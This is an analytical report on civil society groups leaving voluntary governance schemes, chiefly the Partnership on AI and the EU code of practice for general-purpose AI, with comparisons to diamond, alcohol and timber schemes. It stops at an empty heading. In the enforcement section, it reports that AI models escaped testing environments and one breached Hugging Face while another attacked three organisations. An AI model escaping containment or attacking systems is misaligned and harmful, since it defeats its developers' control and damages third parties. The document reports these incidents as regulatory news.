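Non-profits outnumber companies among the members, though not all of them are civil society groups in the sense used here. Partnership on AI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) counts 74 of the 119 members as civil society, including OpenAI, the ChatGPT developer then controlled by a non-profit, and the foundation of BSA, a software industry trade group.

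Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* says partners are supposed to apply the partnership's best practices in their own organisations, but the guidance does not bind them. Members of the Global Network Initiative at least accepted outside assessments. The partnership publishes its members' names but rarely reveals which of them contributed to a given policy paper, as VentureBeat noted in 2020. Outsiders therefore struggle to tell whether a rights group shaped a paper or was only a member of the partnership.

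### Academics who wanted to quit in 2018

Almost two years before Access Now resigned, researchers at the MIT Media Lab, an academic member, argued for leaving the partnership. One of them describes the dispute in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). In November 2018 the partnership's staff asked academic members to help with a statement on a California bill that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of algorithms to assess defendants awaiting trial. The researchers opposed such tools outright. The tools learn from arrest and conviction records, which are a poor guide to how people behave. The partnership's draft instead set out minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly.

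In December the researcher and his colleagues urged the lab's director, Joichi Ito, to leave the partnership. The researcher wanted academic and non-profit members to quit, make a public statement and form their own alliance. Ito privately agreed that the partnership tended to "water down" the lab's objections, but the lab stayed and was still a partner in 2025. The staff did add a sentence to the statement acknowledging that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone, without an individual hearing.

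The researcher thought this concession came easily because none of the large corporate members sold pretrial risk tools. Several did sell facial recognition. The partnership's later actions fit his explanation. In a 2019 report, it called on courts to stop relying on such tools until they met basic requirements. In April 2020 it argued that US prisons should not use an algorithm called PATTERN to choose which prisoners to send home during the pandemic. An earlier version had rated only 7% of Black men as minimum risk, against 30% of white men, according to the partnership's report for that year. On facial recognition, the partnership produced an educational resource and took no position on whether anyone should use the technology.

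Two technologies are a small sample, and the partnership may have had more expertise in criminal justice. But a group whose main demand was a ban on facial recognition had reason to doubt that it would ever get the partnership's support.

### Why Access Now joined, and why it left

Partnership on AI's *New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* (2019) lists Access Now as one of nine organisations admitted on 15 May 2019. Access Now hoped to contribute research on human rights and push for ways to hold companies to account. In its announcement, it wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that governments also needed to enforce existing law and create new binding safeguards. One of its staff, Fanny Hidvegi, already sat on the European Union's expert group on AI, which gave it a more direct route to lawmakers.

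Access Now resigned 17 months later, on 13 October 2020. In its letter to the partnership, it wrote that it had found "an increasingly smaller role for civil society". It had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. It also thought that members disagreed too radically to produce anything useful for its priorities. Access Now wanted companies and governments to assess the effects of AI on human rights and to accept "red lines" that no use could cross. It was campaigning for an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

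Access Now gave no example of a decision that had excluded civil society, or of a company that had ignored its advice, so these complaints are difficult to check. Its point about bans needs less proof, because Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of facial recognition, and an organisation that worked by consensus would not tell them to stop selling it.

Access Now resigned in a friendly tone, much as EFF had when it left the Global Network Initiative, but it set no conditions for returning. It acknowledged that the partnership's work could not be reconciled with its own positions. It wrote that more governments were becoming open to bans and that it wanted to focus its efforts where they would have the most impact, so the resignation was as much a change in how it spent its time as a protest.

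### "It will still take us some time"

Terah Lyons, the partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat in response that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the partnership had only been running programmes for two years. She expected its work with technology companies to produce results over the following year. As evidence of progress, she said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a competition to detect deepfakes, realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. She also said work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but would not name them.

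Partnership on AI's *Creating Impact Through Community* (2021) lists resources the partnership published for companies that year, including recommendations on publishing risky AI research, advice on documenting AI systems and a paper on working conditions for the people who label training data. Clear cases of companies adopting the partnership's guidance by name came mostly in 2023, later than Lyons had hoped.

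The best example is a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. It covers consent, disclosure and responsible use. The partnership launched it in February 2023 with ten supporters, and it had 18 by the end of the year, including the BBC, Google, Meta (formerly Facebook) and TikTok. Because organisations sign up publicly, this is the closest the partnership has come to a voluntary code of the kind NTIA wanted.

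Supporters also had to write case studies on how they applied the framework. Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 16, including ones from Adobe, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's followed in 2025. That is more than any company did for the 2016 facial recognition best practices. Still, companies described their own conduct, and a case study about one label or product doesn't establish how often a company follows the framework or whether it would have acted differently without it.

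Evidence for the other guidance is thinner:

- **Data workers.** The partnership reported that OpenAI had committed to its guidelines on sourcing this labour while developing GPT-4.
- **Safe release of large AI models.** The guidance of October 2023 had more than ten endorsements by the end of that year, and partners had cited it three times in their own work.
- **AI and jobs.** Thirteen experts and organisations endorsed guidelines on sharing the economic benefits of AI.

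A promise about how a company treats contractors requires more of it than an endorsement, which requires little, but somebody has to check that the company keeps the promise. The Partnership on AI says it is planning an annual assessment of progress on responsible AI and a public "Progress Hub", due to open in spring 2027. The hub will first track actions that come out of international summits, which falls some way short of auditing members.

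Lyons was therefore partly right, since members did eventually adopt some guidance and Access Now left before most of it existed. But that guidance dealt with disclosure, documentation and working conditions, and none of it required a company to stop selling anything. The partnership's annual reports for 2020, 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025 list no guidance on facial recognition. The largest change in company conduct on Access Now's issue had already happened in June 2020, when Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to US police during mass protests over racial justice. VentureBeat did not report that the partnership was involved.

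WITNESS, a human rights group that trains people to use video, had a better experience. It joined in November 2018, six months before Access Now. *WITNESS joins the Partnership on AI*, by its programme director, Gregory, listed misinformation, facial recognition and deepfakes among the issues the group hoped to address, and announced that WITNESS would co-chair a working group that began with AI and media. WITNESS and the partnership later organised meetings for journalists and activists in Africa and South America. WITNESS also supported the synthetic media framework and submitted a case study. It was still a partner in 2025.

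The difference has a lot to do with what each group wanted. Companies can label AI-generated video without giving up much revenue, and a label works better if several of them use it. A ban on facial recognition would have ended a line of business. WITNESS also cared about facial recognition, but it got results on labeling, where its interests and the companies' overlapped.

### Who else left

Few civil society groups left the Partnership on AI. Its *2019 Annual Report* (January 2020) names 50 non-profit partners. A year later, four of them were no longer listed: Access Now, Amnesty International, the trade union federation UNI Global Union, and Doteveryone, a British think tank that had closed. Human Rights Watch was already missing from the January 2020 list, although VentureBeat still called it a member that October. EFF left the list between February 2021 and the end of 2023.

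| Partner | Last known as a partner | First known list without it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | May 2017 | January 2020 | No public reason known |
| Baidu | January 2020 | February 2021 | Weaker finances |
| Access Now | October 2020 | February 2021 | Lack of influence, and its support for bans |
| Amnesty International | January 2020 | February 2021 | No public reason known |
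| UNI Global Union | January 2020 | February 2021 | No public reason known |
| EFF | February 2021 | End of 2023 | No public reason known |

Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and EFF may have left the partnership in protest, since all three had strong views on surveillance and Amnesty disappeared from the membership list in the same year as Access Now. But their memberships could also have lapsed because a budget shrank or the staff member who attended the meetings left. EFF published its reasons when it quit the Global Network Initiative and the facial recognition talks, so its silence here makes a deliberate protest less likely. UNI Global Union also left, but Christina Colclough, who had worked with the partnership on the union's behalf and was quoted in the 2019 report as a UNI official, joined the partnership's board in 2025. By then she was at an organisation called the Why Not Lab.

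Seven companies dropped off the list during 2020, including PayPal, Salesforce and Ernst & Young, more than the number of civil society groups that did. The best documented case is Baidu, the Chinese search company, which left in June. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) reports Lyons's explanation that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021. Baidu does not appear on the partnership's later lists. A company that stops paying for a membership is not protesting against weak standards, so these exits are not evidence about civil society's influence.

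Access Now's resignation did not visibly hurt recruitment either. The partnership had 98 members in February 2021, 95 at the end of that year, 119 in 2023 and 128 in 2024. Its list for 2025 has about 140 names, including the ACLU, CDT, the free-expression group Article 19, Mozilla and WITNESS. The partnership added 13 partners that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, and four more non-profits in April 2026. The following month it received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders, according to Partnership on AI (2026).

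The ACLU became more involved over this period. Esha Bhandari, one of its lawyers, sat on the partnership's committee on AI safety in 2023 and joined the board in 2024. Membership did not require the ACLU to share the partnership's neutrality. It had meanwhile been campaigning for facial recognition bans in the United States, and cities adopted some of these bans while it was a partner.

### The European campaign

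Access Now was working on European AI policy before it resigned. In the summer and autumn of 2020, it published articles on the EU's AI strategy, the risks of facial recognition, and a warning about predictive policing by the European Commission's Margrethe Vestager. A draft leaked in January 2020 showed that the Commission had considered a ban of several years on facial recognition in public places, but it dropped the idea from the version it published in February.

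In November 2020, a month after the resignation, Access Now and other European groups launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against biometric mass surveillance. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, coordinated the campaign. The coalition began a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must answer if a million people sign, but collected fewer than 100,000 signatures. In June 2021, Access Now, Amnesty, EDRi, Human Rights Watch and groups from India and Brazil published an open letter calling for a worldwide ban. More than 170 organisations and individuals signed the letter.

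The Commission had proposed its AI Act that April. The draft prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, but with broad exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban in June 2021. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to remove the exceptions for live use. But national governments wanted to keep police powers, and negotiators restored the exceptions in the final talks that December.

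The Act became law in 2024 and its prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025. Article 5 contains four that deal with biometric data:

| Practice | What is prohibited | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public places | Use for law enforcement | Searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes |
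| Face databases | Untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV | Does not cover targeted collection |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Inferring traits such as race, religion or political opinions | Labelling lawfully acquired datasets, and some police uses |
| Emotion recognition | Use in workplaces and education | Medical and safety purposes |

Police can use an exception for live identification only if a national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves, although in an emergency they can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The Act sets looser conditions for facial recognition on recorded footage, and it does not apply to national security. A city could therefore keep cameras that can identify everyone who walks past, as long as the police turned on the live search only when an exception applied. Access Now had wanted to stop governments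 from building that capacity at all, and it called the Act a failure for human rights when Parliament approved it in March 2024.

The prohibition on collecting faces from the internet is stronger, and it covers the method Clearview AI used to build its database. But the rule on live identification applies only to law enforcement. For shops and advertisers that want to identify passers-by, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has generally required explicit consent or another narrow legal ground since 2018. US trade associations would not agree to protect strangers on a public street in 2015, but the regulation already protected them from European companies before Access Now joined the partnership.

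### What leaving added

Access Now, one of the campaign's more experienced groups, probably contributed to the prohibitions, but its resignation probably made very little difference. It had worked on the same issues as a member of the Partnership and had access to EU policymakers through the expert group. The coalition would have been almost as large without it, and the data protection authorities had their own legal reasons for supporting a ban.

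A group could lobby for strict European rules whether it stayed in the partnership, left it or never joined. Article 19 took part in Reclaim Your Face while remaining a partner. The Center for Democracy & Technology also stayed, and the contents page of its *A Path Forward for Democracy* (2023) lists a chapter on its European office's fight for human rights in EU legislation. Many groups in EDRi's network had never been partners, and EDRi (2023) describes the network as a leading critic of wider police powers and mass surveillance in 2022.

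Access Now's exit also did not remove an obstacle to legislation. The partnership had taken no position on facial recognition, so its members had no consensus text to cite against a ban. Access Now's refusal to sign would have mattered more if the partnership had been about to endorse bias testing as an alternative to a ban.

The best argument for leaving is that it saved staff time. Access Now could use the hours it had spent in the partnership's meetings to work on a law that was about to be written, though nobody has published how many hours that was. It also no longer had to lend its name to work it did not support. It lost little by leaving, since the partnership was not going to help with a ban, but it did lose any chance to influence the guidance on synthetic media and data workers that several large companies later adopted.

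## The EU code for general-purpose AI: one group leaves, others stay

Unlike the earlier codes, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI followed a law. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, binds companies whether or not they sign the code, and the code sets out one way to comply. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), an international press freedom group, left the talks on the code in April 2025. Other civil society groups had similar complaints but stayed, so leaving and staying can be compared within the same talks.

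### A voluntary way to meet binding duties

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learns from a large amount of data and can perform many different tasks. Under the Act, the companies that supply these models, called providers, must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, and keep the models secure.

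The Act states these duties broadly and leaves the technical detail to the code (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*). The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). But following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance (the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*). A provider that refuses to sign must show compliance in another way.

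Companies therefore faced the kind of fallback rule that Kaminski had found missing from the NTIA talks. If the code failed, they would still have to obey the Act, and the Commission could write common rules itself. But companies also had some leverage, because the Commission needed them to sign. One civil society participant said that without their signatures the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources".

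Civil society groups had less to bargain with because only providers sign this code, so groups that left could withdraw only their participation. They also had no need to provoke a new law, because legislators had already passed one. The danger was that a narrow code would become the accepted reading of that law and so displace part of it.

### Separate workshops for model providers

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code. They led four working groups, and Lacourt, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes these groups as part of a process under Article 56 of the Act. The Act's Advisory Forum, which some press reports confuse with the participants, is a separate body under Article 67 that advises the Commission and the member states' AI Board.

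The European Commission says its AI Office, which is responsible for these models, held the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. About 1,000 participants commented on successive drafts. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated these arrangements using interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that 15 US companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the organisations invited to the provider workshops. Around 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops, and insiders said the AI Office never sent them the minutes it had promised.

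For the meetings open to everyone, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, though insiders said it sometimes avoided controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said they could respond to other speakers only with emojis.

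Some obstacles were more basic. Participants had to apply to speak about a document before the AI Office had shared it. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up later to find allies.

Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other organisations did outnumber the developers, but many civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the entire process.

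Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain offered a better defence, saying that the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all, so the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The chairs also had a practical reason to question the companies, since they would have to carry out the measures, but that doesn't explain why nobody else received the minutes.

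The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, received a Microsoft partner award at the end of 2024, while it was working on the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. This gave them less influence than drafting the text would have, but summarising hundreds of comments affects which ones the drafters notice.

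### Reporters Without Borders leaves

The chairs published the third draft on 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) called this the last drafting round. The draft contained two commitments for all providers and 16 on safety and security for providers whose models posed systemic risk. Participants could comment until 30 March, according to LexisNexis' *Commission experts publish third draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

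RSF announced its exit on 2 April. It said it was leaving because the draft had no safeguards for the right to information and the technology industry had too much influence over the process, according to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations*.

The first complaint reflected what Reporters Without Borders (RSF) had wanted from the EU for some time. Its *AI and the Right to Information* (2024) called for comprehensive regulation to protect the right to reliable information, and for public support for AI systems that people could rely on for news. During the talks on the code, RSF warned about deepfakes, propaganda and language models that systematically produce inaccurate information. Its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the third draft did not contain "a single concrete provision" against the dangers AI posed to reliable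 information.

Bruttin also said that RSF had not been heard and would not play the "useful idiots" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). Like the advocates who left the facial recognition talks, RSF did not want its presence to lend credibility to a text it opposed.

RSF left three days after the deadline for comments, when the chairs were about to finish the text in private. It therefore gave up much less than the nine groups that walked out in 2015, a year before the facial recognition text was finished. Because RSF left so late, the case can't show what would have happened to the code if RSF had left after the first draft.

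### The groups that stayed

Some of the groups that stayed were just as unhappy with the third draft. Sixteen organisations and individuals signed *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories included Article 19, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights and the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, but not RSF.

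They objected mainly to an appendix of risks that providers could choose whether to assess. In the third draft, it included child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and risks to fundamental rights. The second draft had required providers to assess large-scale illegal discrimination, but Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that this should be optional. The chairs moved it to the optional list.

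The letter explained how this would weaken other parts of the code. Outside evaluators would examine only the risks a provider had selected, and the provider could refuse to share information about other risks with companies building on its model. If a provider decided that discrimination was not a systemic risk, evaluators might never test for it, and a company using the model to rank job applicants might not learn that the model favoured men.

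The signatories answered three arguments for the third draft:

- **Companies could comply more easily if the code followed the safety frameworks they already used.** The signatories replied that, with one exception, the frameworks cited did not seriously address human rights or child abuse.
- **These risks arise when another company turns a model into a product.** The signatories replied that choices made in training the model also create them, and that the Act makes model providers responsible too.
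- **A systemic risk has to result from a model's unusually advanced capabilities.** The signatories replied that a model's reach could also make its effects systemic.

The third argument is the hardest to settle. Article 3(65) of the Act defines a systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, which supports the chairs. But the definition also expressly includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. The chairs could reasonably ask for a link to a model's capabilities, but that doesn't seem to justify making a whole category named in the Act optional.

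Members of the European Parliament had made this objection on 25 March, a week before RSF left. Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, wrote to Virkkunen with negotiators from four political groups. Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states during Spain's presidency, also signed the letter. They said they had never meant these assessments to be voluntary, and called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" to rewrite the law through a code.

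This letter carried an authority that no civil society group had, because its signatories had negotiated the Act and could say what they had agreed. Parliament had no vote on the code, but the Commission would need its cooperation on later digital legislation.

Other groups stayed because they feared that leaving would only weaken the code. One anonymous representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that taking part allowed the authorities to "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum standards might fall further without civil society there. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) had members in three of the four working groups and still warned publicly that the third draft was moving away from "the spirit of the EU AI Act".

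### Pressure from every side

Meanwhile, the Commission was hearing from many others. Fortune (2025) reported that a coalition of journalists, publishers, and film and music companies opposed the draft because it thought the copyright provisions were too weak. Spain wanted a comprehensive revision, according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. In May, a French Senate committee issued its own *Political Opinion on the General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

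Companies and the United States applied most of the pressure in the other direction. Google and Microsoft said the code went beyond the Act, and the US government's mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code. The AI Office missed its 2 May deadline, saying that all participants had asked for more time to comment.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission gave a few leading US companies privileged access late in the process. Members of Parliament later complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had no say on significant late changes. If these accounts are correct, the inequality RSF complained of continued after it left.

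### What changed between March and July

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, with 40 measures in total.

The largest change for the groups that stayed is in how providers look for systemic risks. Signatories have to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then decide which risks from their own model are systemic. Four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

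| Demand | Who made it | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific protection for reliable information | RSF | None, according to RSF | No dedicated measure, but freedom of information is an example of a risk to consider |
| Compulsory assessment of risks to fundamental rights | Groups that stayed, members of Parliament | Optional | Providers must consider them, then judge whether they are systemic |
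| Compulsory assessment of sexual abuse material and non-consensual images | Groups that stayed | Optional | Examples of risks to consider, but not among the four that always count |
| Independent evaluation by default | WITNESS | Weaker than before | Compulsory for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Stronger copyright protection | Rights-holders | "Reasonable efforts" on several points | Signatories must respect opt-outs and accept complaints |
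| Less industry influence over drafting | RSF, several groups that stayed | Separate provider workshops | Providers reportedly saw the final draft before Parliament did |

The groups that stayed did not get everything they wanted on fundamental rights. They had asked the chairs to put these risks on the list of systemic risks itself. Under the final text, a provider must consider discrimination but can still conclude that it is not a systemic risk of its model. That is better than an appendix providers could ignore, though much depends on whether the AI Office challenges weak assessments.

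The code addresses RSF's concerns less fully. Harmful manipulation covers some organised propaganda, but it does not obviously cover a chatbot that makes ordinary errors about the news. None of the 40 measures deals specifically with access to reliable information.

RSF had also raised deepfakes, which the law addresses outside this code. Since August 2026 the Act has required companies to label them, and more than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act* reported that civil society groups took part in workshops on that code. WITNESS also sent detailed proposals for it. RSF's exit cannot explain the labelling duty, because the duty was already in the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

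### Who got the credit

Benifei said he and his colleagues had secured "important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright protections". He and Michael McNamara, who jointly led Parliament's working group on the Act, called the code a "first level of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. Both also complained, along with other members, about late changes that had weakened public transparency and the rules on assessing and reducing risks.

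WITNESS, the human rights group that had also stayed in the Partnership on AI, was fairly positive. Its *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* called some changes an important answer to civil society's demands and welcomed the broader approach to systemic risk, but WITNESS still thought the Commission had put companies' interests first. It regretted the lack of a "more robust" requirement for outside evaluation but also praised the code for requiring audits, so its verdict on that demand is unclear.

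Journalists' organisations were harsher. The European Federation of Journalists objected to the separate template for disclosing training data because providers need to name only the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' union DJV said the AI Office was giving authors "stones instead of bread". Industry groups were also dissatisfied. The Computer & Communications Industry Association thought the final code was too prescriptive and went beyond the Act.

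None of these accounts credits RSF with a change. A large effect is also unlikely because the legislators had made the same central objection a week before RSF left. The revisions match what the legislators and the remaining groups requested more closely than anything only RSF wanted. RSF's exit did add to the publicity, and De La Feld reported it alongside the legislators' letter as another sign that the code was in trouble.

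It's also hard to show that staying worked. Van der Geest said the AI Office held only one workshop for civil society, after the third draft, and told participants to expect "only minor changes". Yet the treatment of fundamental rights changed considerably afterwards. The AI Office may have listened more than it let on, but the legislators' intervention explains the change at least as well. The groups that stayed had given the chairs detailed objections to the text, which probably made it easier to act on the legislators' pressure.

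After RSF left, the Commission still presented the code as a joint product, and Virkkunen said AI stakeholders had "co-designed" it. Hundreds of organisations were still involved, so one departure gave the public little reason to doubt this.

### Most large providers sign

OpenAI said in July that it would sign the code, while Google and Anthropic had not yet announced a decision, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported.

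On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment that the code was adequate, and the AI Office released the list of signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

That is far more support than the NTIA codes attracted, most likely because of the Act. A company that ignored NTIA's codes avoided new obligations, but Meta still had to comply with the Act and would now have to explain how it did so without the code.

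### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take into account a provider's commitments under a code when it sets a fine, so signing could reduce a penalty.

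The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected them either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. If that is right, the code has become a benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta, and the wording that civil society groups fought over in spring 2025 matters for them too.

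The first serious cases concern two signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

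According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the office's requests to providers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. External evaluation was one of the subjects WITNESS had pressed during the drafting. Virkkunen's examples did not include the right to information or discrimination, although the Commission has said providers of the most advanced models must address threats to fundamental rights.

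The cases may depend on whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from testing. Some lawyers think it doesn't cover them, but people familiar with the Commission's thinking say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and preparing formal investigations, but had opened none, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

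Civil society groups can also now intervene by filing complaints, which wasn't possible while the chairs were drafting the code. Under Article 85 of the Act, any person or organisation can complain about a suspected violation, and the AI Office now runs a complaint tool and a separate whistleblower channel. RSF can use the complaint tool on the same terms as the groups that stayed.

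## What other industries and research on self-regulation show

Civil society groups also walked out of schemes on diamonds, alcohol and timber between 2011 and 2018, so legislators have had time to respond. Economists and political scientists have used models and experiments to study whether a voluntary code reduces demand for legislation. They have done much less research on what happens to that demand when critics leave.

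### Diamonds: a founder gives up

The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, is an international certification scheme that tries to keep conflict diamonds out of the legal trade. It defines these as rough diamonds that rebel groups sell to pay for wars against governments. More than 75 countries carry it out through national legislation and import and export controls, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Has Kimberly Process Lost Its Sparkle?* It is more binding than the codes on privacy and AI because, although countries choose whether to join, diamond traders in those that do have to obey their laws.

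Global Witness (2011), a group that investigates how natural resources pay for conflict and corruption, was the first NGO to expose the trade in conflict diamonds, and it played a key role in setting up the Kimberley Process. In June 2011 it and the rest of the scheme's civil society coalition walked out of a meeting in Kinshasa because the scheme was not dealing with human rights abuses linked to diamonds. It left for good on 5 December 2011. It accused the scheme of failing to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and of being unwilling to act on blatant breaches of its rules, according to Mail & Guardian's *Kimberley Process left in the lurch over diamond dispute* (2011).

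The last straw was a decision to authorise exports from companies in Zimbabwe's diamond fields, where state forces had killed miners. The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds covers rebel groups but not governments. The whole coalition's walkout in June had not prevented the decision.

In its exit statement, Global Witness blamed the governments that run the scheme and said most of them showed no interest in reform. These governments decide by consensus, so one that profits from the diamonds in question can block a change. That government loses very little when a campaign group leaves.

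The Kimberley Process continued after Global Witness left, and other groups stayed in its coalition. Mines and Communities' *Campaign Group pulls out of 'failing' Blood Diamonds scheme* (2011) reported that Global Witness, which had been an official observer, said it would still work with other NGOs to reform the sector. About a decade later, Global Witness wrote in *Kimberley Process* that diamonds associated with abuses were still "contaminating global markets". Global Witness has an interest in showing that it was right to leave. But the participating governments did keep the narrow definition for more than a decade afterwards, so the exit had no visible effect on that definition.

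### Alcohol: the health groups leave together

The European Commission chaired the EU Alcohol and Health Forum, which brought drinks companies and public health groups together. The forum was part of an EU alcohol strategy that ran out in 2012. On 22 May 2015 the health commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, announced that he had no plans for a new strategy. On 2 June more than 20 public health groups resigned from the forum, according to Brauwelt's *NGOs resign from EU's Alcohol and Health Forum* (2015).

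The groups included the European Alcohol Policy Alliance, the European Public Health Alliance and London's Royal College of Physicians. In their press release, EPHA's *NGOs Resign from Alcohol and Health Forum as Commission Ignores Member State* (2015), they complained that the commissioner was defying both national governments and the European Parliament, which had asked for a new strategy. They also wrote that there was little evidence that the alcohol industry's voluntary measures worked, and that they had too few chances to discuss policy without vested interests present. BeverageDaily's *Public health NGOs resign from EU alcohol and health forum* (2015) reported that trade bodies representing Diageo, Heineken and others defended the forum.

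Like EFF when it left the Global Network Initiative, the health groups were mainly protesting against a government, though they left together and EFF left alone. On 2 June 2021, six years to the day after they left, a group of MEPs submitted a written question about relaunching the forum. In *Relaunch of the European Alcohol and Health Forum*, Maxová, Hautala and colleagues (2021) called the forum a "crucial platform" and traced its problems to the health groups' departure.

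This is the strongest sign in these cases that a walkout can disable a scheme. The forum existed mainly to get industry and public health groups talking, so it could not continue with industry alone. In the US facial recognition talks, by contrast, the trade associations could still finish a document after the advocates left. But the Commission had already abandoned the strategy that gave the forum its purpose, so the forum might have faded anyway.

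### Timber: one part of Greenpeace leaves

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies forests, and companies can then label wood from them as responsibly produced. Greenpeace International (2018), a founding member, announced on 26 March 2018 that it would not renew its membership. It said the FSC had become a "tool for forestry and timber extraction", according to ABC News' *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018). The FSC denied allowing deforestation.

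Greenpeace International still saw some value in certification. One of its campaign leaders, Matt Daggett, called robust timber certification "a helpful but imperfect tool" in Eco-Business' *Greenpeace International ends its Forest Stewardship Council membership*. Greenpeace's national offices could decide for themselves whether to stay in the FSC, and those in Canada, the United States and New Zealand did, according to FSC (2018). Greenpeace USA (2018) said the FSC applied its rules unevenly around the world, but it thought certification in North America could still help indigenous peoples and threatened animals such as the woodland caribou.

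That position is reasonable, but it made the protest easy to play down. FSC US's *Statement about Greenpeace International* (2018) said "Greenpeace USA remains strongly supportive" and attributed the exit to Greenpeace's decision three years earlier to decentralise. The FSC lost an important founder's international membership but could still point to Greenpeace offices among its members. A legislator looking for proof that certification had failed would have found the message confusing.

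### Laws that followed the three exits

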